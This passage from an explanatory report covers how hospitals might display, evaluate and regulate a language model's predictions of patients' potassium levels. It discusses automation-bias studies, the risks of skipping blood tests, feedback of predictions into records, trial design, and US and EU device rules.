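The 38 per cent is itself uncertain. According to *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025), a person's estimated risk can vary greatly with the developer's modelling choices and the population behind the model, and a larger dataset doesn't remove this variation. Another reasonable model might give the same patient a risk of 25 or 50 per cent, so "about 40 per cent" is a better label than "38.2 per cent". A hospital with two validated models could show both estimates.

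The word "predicted" should be part of the text, because doctors copy values into notes and messages, where colours and icons disappear. The display should also give the last measured potassium and its time, because a prediction of 4.0 means something different after a result of 4.1 this morning than after one of 5.6 three days ago.

### How clinicians respond to AI predictions

Wrong advice can harm a clinician's decisions more than correct advice improves them. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study, 50 general practitioners assessed skin lesions before and after seeing advice from a fictitious AI. The table gives the change in correct decisions in percentage points and the change in confidence in points.

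| AI advice | Correct diagnosis | Correct management | Doctor's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, everyday cases | +13.2 | +7.6 | +12.7 |
| Right, another group of cases | +16.5 | +18.5 | +1.5 |
| Wrong | −24 | −29 | +5.7 |

The wrong advice made doctors' decisions worse, yet they became more confident. If the changes for everyday cases held generally, the advice would have to be right about 65 per cent of the time to improve diagnosis and 79 per cent of the time to improve management. These figures are rough because the right and wrong advice concerned different lesions.

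A prediction can also help clinicians. *Development of an artificial intelligence bacteremia prediction model* tested a model that predicts bacteria in the blood. With its predictions, physicians detected a larger share of true infections with no change in specificity, the share of uninfected patients they correctly identified. The model performed about equally well whether the physicians felt certain or uncertain, so it could add information when they lacked confidence.

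Few studies have tested whether showing uncertainty improves these decisions. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review of earlier experiments, found only two that told clinicians how certain the AI was. In one, this information improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI's stated certainty was high, possibly because they relied on it too much. In the other, explanations of uncertain recommendations helped experts but not non-experts.

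These results suggest that a narrow interval could be riskier than no interval if the model is overconfident. A doctor might question a bare 4.0 but accept "4.0, range 3.9 to 4.1". A hospital should therefore check the coverage of its intervals before it displays them.

The same review reports that clinicians agreed with AI output more often when it was an instruction than when it was a neutral description of the case. For potassium, a doctor shown "38% chance of exceeding 5.0" still has to decide whether to treat, but one shown "give treatment for high potassium" may simply agree, whether or not the prediction is right.

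Withholding doubtful predictions can also lead clinicians to miss conditions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared 259 clinicians' decisions about hospital patients when the clinicians saw no AI predictions, all of them, or only some. Withholding some predictions reduced the overall harm from automation bias (relying too much on a computer's suggestion), but clinicians missed more conditions that patients had. Some may have taken the absence of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A potassium display that stays blank when the model is uncertain could have the same effect, so it should show a message that no reliable prediction is available and that the patient may need a test.

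The experiment also gave withholding an unrealistic advantage. The researchers knew the right answers and withheld every incorrect prediction, along with some correct ones. A real system can only estimate which predictions are wrong, so it will show some incorrect ones.

None of these experiments compared a laboratory prediction shown alone with one shown with an interval, but a hospital could run that comparison using the three potassium displays. Each doctor should see the displays in random order. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) used a fixed order for breast tissue images, from no AI to labels alone to probabilities, so any improvement could have come from practice. The test should also include cases without AI, as *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) does. That study also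 compares clinicians' decisions with a simulation of always following the AI, which helps show whether their own judgement adds anything.

Studies comparing ways to display a predicted value should measure what doctors do. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* measures physicians' ratings of an AI tool's effectiveness and of their confidence in it. The protocol in *Understanding Physician's Perspectives on AI in Health Care* comes closer, because it randomly varies the AI's stated certainty and includes questions about hypothetical decisions. For potassium, researchers could count how often each display leads doctors to order a test, treat a patient whose level is normal, or miss a high level.

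### The proposal to skip blood tests

Im and colleagues suggest using LabTOP's confident predictions directly and ordering a blood test only when the model is uncertain. They cite a 2018 study reporting that intensive-care patients often have one to four blood tests a day and that repeated blood draws are a major cause of their anaemia. Fewer tests would also reduce discomfort for patients and work for staff. A prediction is available immediately, while a laboratory result can take hours.

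There is a reasonable argument for starting with the most predictable tests, because if a model correctly gives a 99 per cent chance that a result will be normal, measuring it will rarely change the treatment. *Psychosis Prognosis Predictor* shows the effect of a confidence cut-off when predicting something different, the outcome of treatment for a first episode of psychosis. Accuracy rose as the researchers ignored more of the model's uncertain predictions, but the model then informed decisions for fewer patients.

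Skipping a test may save less blood than it seems, because a laboratory often measures potassium, sodium, creatinine and other substances from the same tube. Skipping potassium saves no blood if the doctor still needs the creatinine. Suppose a tube serves seven tests and the model is confident about each 80 per cent of the time. If its confidence in each test were independent of the others, it would be confident about all seven only 21 per cent of the time.

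Im and colleagues acknowledge that they tested LabTOP only on past records and that its value in live care is unproven. LabTOP's average error for potassium is also close to the largest error that US rules allow a laboratory for a single result. The more serious problems come from removing the tests.

### What the model can't learn from ordered tests

A laboratory result exists only if someone ordered the test. Let $x$ be the patient's record, $o$ mean that a doctor orders a potassium test, and $n$ mean that nobody does. The distribution of potassium for all patients with that record is

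$$P(y \mid x) = P(o \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, o) + P(n \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, n)$$

The training data contain results only for the patients whose doctors ordered a test, so the model learns $P(y \mid x, o)$. It has no data on $P(y \mid x, n)$.

Suppose a nurse notices muscle weakness at 3 a.m., and a doctor orders a potassium test without recording the reason. From many such cases, a model could learn that potassium results at 3 a.m. are often abnormal. If the hospital then asks for a 3 a.m. prediction for every patient, the predictions will be too abnormal for those sleeping comfortably. Predictions can also be too normal. If doctors rarely test patients who seem well, the model will have seen few patients who have dangerously high potassium but no symptoms.

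This problem is smaller if the model only replaces tests that a doctor has already ordered, because those patients resemble the ones in the training data. But this resemblance will weaken over time, because doctors who expect a prediction may order tests for different patients, and skipped tests leave the model with older results to work from.

A hospital that never tests patients with confident predictions also can't measure how often those predictions are wrong. It finds an error only when a patient becomes ill or has a later test, and by then the potassium level may have changed.

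Doctors may not correct the model's errors even when they see the evidence. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians saw an AI's classifications along with the outcomes of giving or withholding a treatment, and struggled to learn from outcomes that contradicted the AI. When doctors skip a test, they don't get a result that could contradict the model's prediction.

A hospital could test a random tenth of the patients whose tests it would otherwise skip. This gives an unbiased estimate of the error, but finding rare errors takes many tests. If 2 per cent of the skipped tests would have shown a dangerous level, a random sample of 100 would include none of them 13 per cent of the time. The hospital would need 149 tests for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

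### When predictions become history

A predicted value can also corrupt later predictions if the hospital stores it as a laboratory result. Suppose a patient's potassium is 4.0 today and rises by 0.3 a day, and the model tends to repeat the last value. It predicts 4.0 for tomorrow, and the software saves that number in the record. The next day the model reads two results of 4.0 and predicts 4.0 again. After four days the record still shows a potassium of 4.0, while the true level is 5.2.

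The stable record may also make the model more confident, which leads to more skipped tests. If the hospital trains a new model on these records, that model will learn from the old model's guesses.

Predictions should have their own type of entry in the record, with the model version and the time. The software should keep them out of the model's input and future training data. It should also remove a prediction from the main display when a measured result arrives or the predicted time has passed.

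### A trial of fewer blood tests

The safest early use is to show the prediction only while the laboratory is processing the sample. The doctor gets information sooner, and the hospital can soon check each prediction against the measured result. This doesn't reduce the amount of blood drawn, but it provides the evidence a hospital needs before it skips any tests. The model could also recommend extra tests for patients with a high predicted risk, since a false alarm there leads only to an unnecessary blood sample.

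A trial of skipping tests could then proceed in three stages:

1. Run the model on every ordered test without showing doctors the predictions. Use these results to fix the model version, the decoding settings and the rule for skipping a test.
2. Randomly assign wards to usual testing, usual testing with smaller blood tubes, or the skipping rule. Smaller tubes also reduce blood loss, and they do so without losing any information.
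3. Test every patient's potassium each morning in all three groups, and apply the rule only to additional tests. The hospital then has the same chance of finding a morning abnormality in each group.

Randomising wards is better than randomising patients, because a doctor who sees predictions for some patients may change how they test others. The trial should measure benefit by the volume of blood taken, the fall in haemoglobin and the number of transfusions. The main safety outcome should be serious harm from an abnormal potassium level, including harm from late treatment.

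Such a trial has to be large to show that skipping tests is safe, though a small one could show that patients lose less blood. Suppose that 1 per cent of patients suffer this harm under usual testing, and that the trial must rule out an increase of half a percentage point. To have an 80 per cent chance of success if skipping is equally safe, and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly accepting a harmful rule, it needs about 4,900 patients in each group. Randomising wards rather than individual patients raises that number, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes.

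### US rules on decision support

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final since January, explains which programs fall outside that definition. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a presentation from March, lists four conditions that a program must meet to be exempt:

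1. It doesn't analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory device, or a pattern of repeated measurements from a monitoring system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decision instead of directing it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

It is unclear whether a potassium prediction meets the condition on signals. A program that generates a test result from a laboratory device's signal does not meet it, but LabTOP uses results already in the record, and the FDA's examples don't cover predicted results.

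Timing is a clearer obstacle. The FDA does not intend to regulate a program that predicts the risk of future heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and similar information, if it meets the other conditions. If the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA treats it as a device, because the doctor has less time to question the output. The FDA also treats sepsis alarms as devices. A program that predicts a hospital patient's potassium for the next morning would therefore probably count as a device, especially if it issues alerts.

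Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA hasn't said how far ahead a program must predict to avoid review. They also note that the new version of the guidance drops the 2022 statement that any risk score for a specific disease is a reason for regulation. A developer therefore can't assume that adding "38%" to the display makes the program a device, or that removing it makes the program exempt.

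### US guidance for AI devices

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which is still a draft, describes the evidence that developers should submit for programs that are medical devices. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026.

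The draft recommends calibration analysis for tools that predict outcomes, and confidence intervals for all performance measures. It also recommends results for important patient groups, an explanation of what the output means, and, where appropriate, a comparison of clinicians working with and without the device. A public summary should describe the statistical confidence of the predictions.

Some devices, such as potassium predictors, estimate a quantity that an accepted method already measures. The FDA suggests that these devices may need a precision study, which checks how much the output varies when someone repeats the measurement. A model that uses greedy decoding on a deterministic server would pass easily even if its predictions were wrong, so the developer also needs to test accuracy and the coverage of the intervals.

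The rules for generative AI are less developed. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. Comments closed on 19 October. DHInsights quotes the paper's warning that evaluation methods for software with fixed outputs may not suit generative AI. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes a proposal to combine standard tests with checks on real patients, including running a program in the background before doctors use it. Lenz objects that the FDA paper acknowledges that outputs vary but doesn't discuss how developers should set the requirements for judging them.

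For a sampled potassium prediction, a developer could set requirements for the whole procedure, specifying the number of draws, how to summarize them, the required coverage, and the largest acceptable difference between repeated runs. Developers have little precedent to follow. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

### Reporting guidelines, EU law and laboratory standards

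TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of clinical prediction models, covers calibration and the ability to separate patients by risk. Researchers who follow it also specify what the model outputs and how they chose any threshold. TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 extension for language models, adds the settings used to generate text, such as the temperature and random seed. A study that reports only "potassium error 0.3 mmol/L" would not meet either checklist. Both checklists cover how researchers describe a study, and following them doesn't make a model safe to use.

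In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation places software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, which normally requires an independent body to assess it. Software that works mainly from laboratory results may instead come under the regulation for in vitro diagnostic devices. The EU's AI Act treats AI devices that need such an assessment as high-risk. It requires their instructions to state their accuracy and their design to help users stay aware of automation bias. These duties don't yet apply to medical devices in late 2026, as the Act originally set them to start in August 2027. The laws don't prescribe greedy decoding or sampling, so the developer has to justify the choice.

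The 2022 version of ISO 15189, a standard for medical laboratories, requires them to evaluate the uncertainty of their measurements and to give this information to users on request. This uncertainty applies to the measurement of a sample, so it doesn't describe how a patient's potassium may change overnight. A model trained on measured results learns a spread that already includes measurement error, so a hospital that added the laboratory's uncertainty to the model's interval would count that error twice.

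### A checklist for reviewers

- Does the display, including any text that a doctor copies from it, label the value as predicted and give the time it refers to and the last measured result?
- Does it name the summary, such as the median, and give a range and the probability of crossing the threshold that matters for treatment?
- Did the developer measure calibration and coverage on local patients, with the same model version and decoding settings that the hospital will use?
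- Does the display clearly state when no reliable prediction is available?
- Did the developer test clinicians' decisions with the display, including cases where the prediction was wrong?
- Does the software store predictions separately from laboratory results and keep them out of the model's input?
- If predictions replace tests, does the hospital still test a random sample of those patients, and what error rate would make it stop?
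- Has someone checked the device rules for this exact use, including how far ahead the model predicts and whether it sends alerts?
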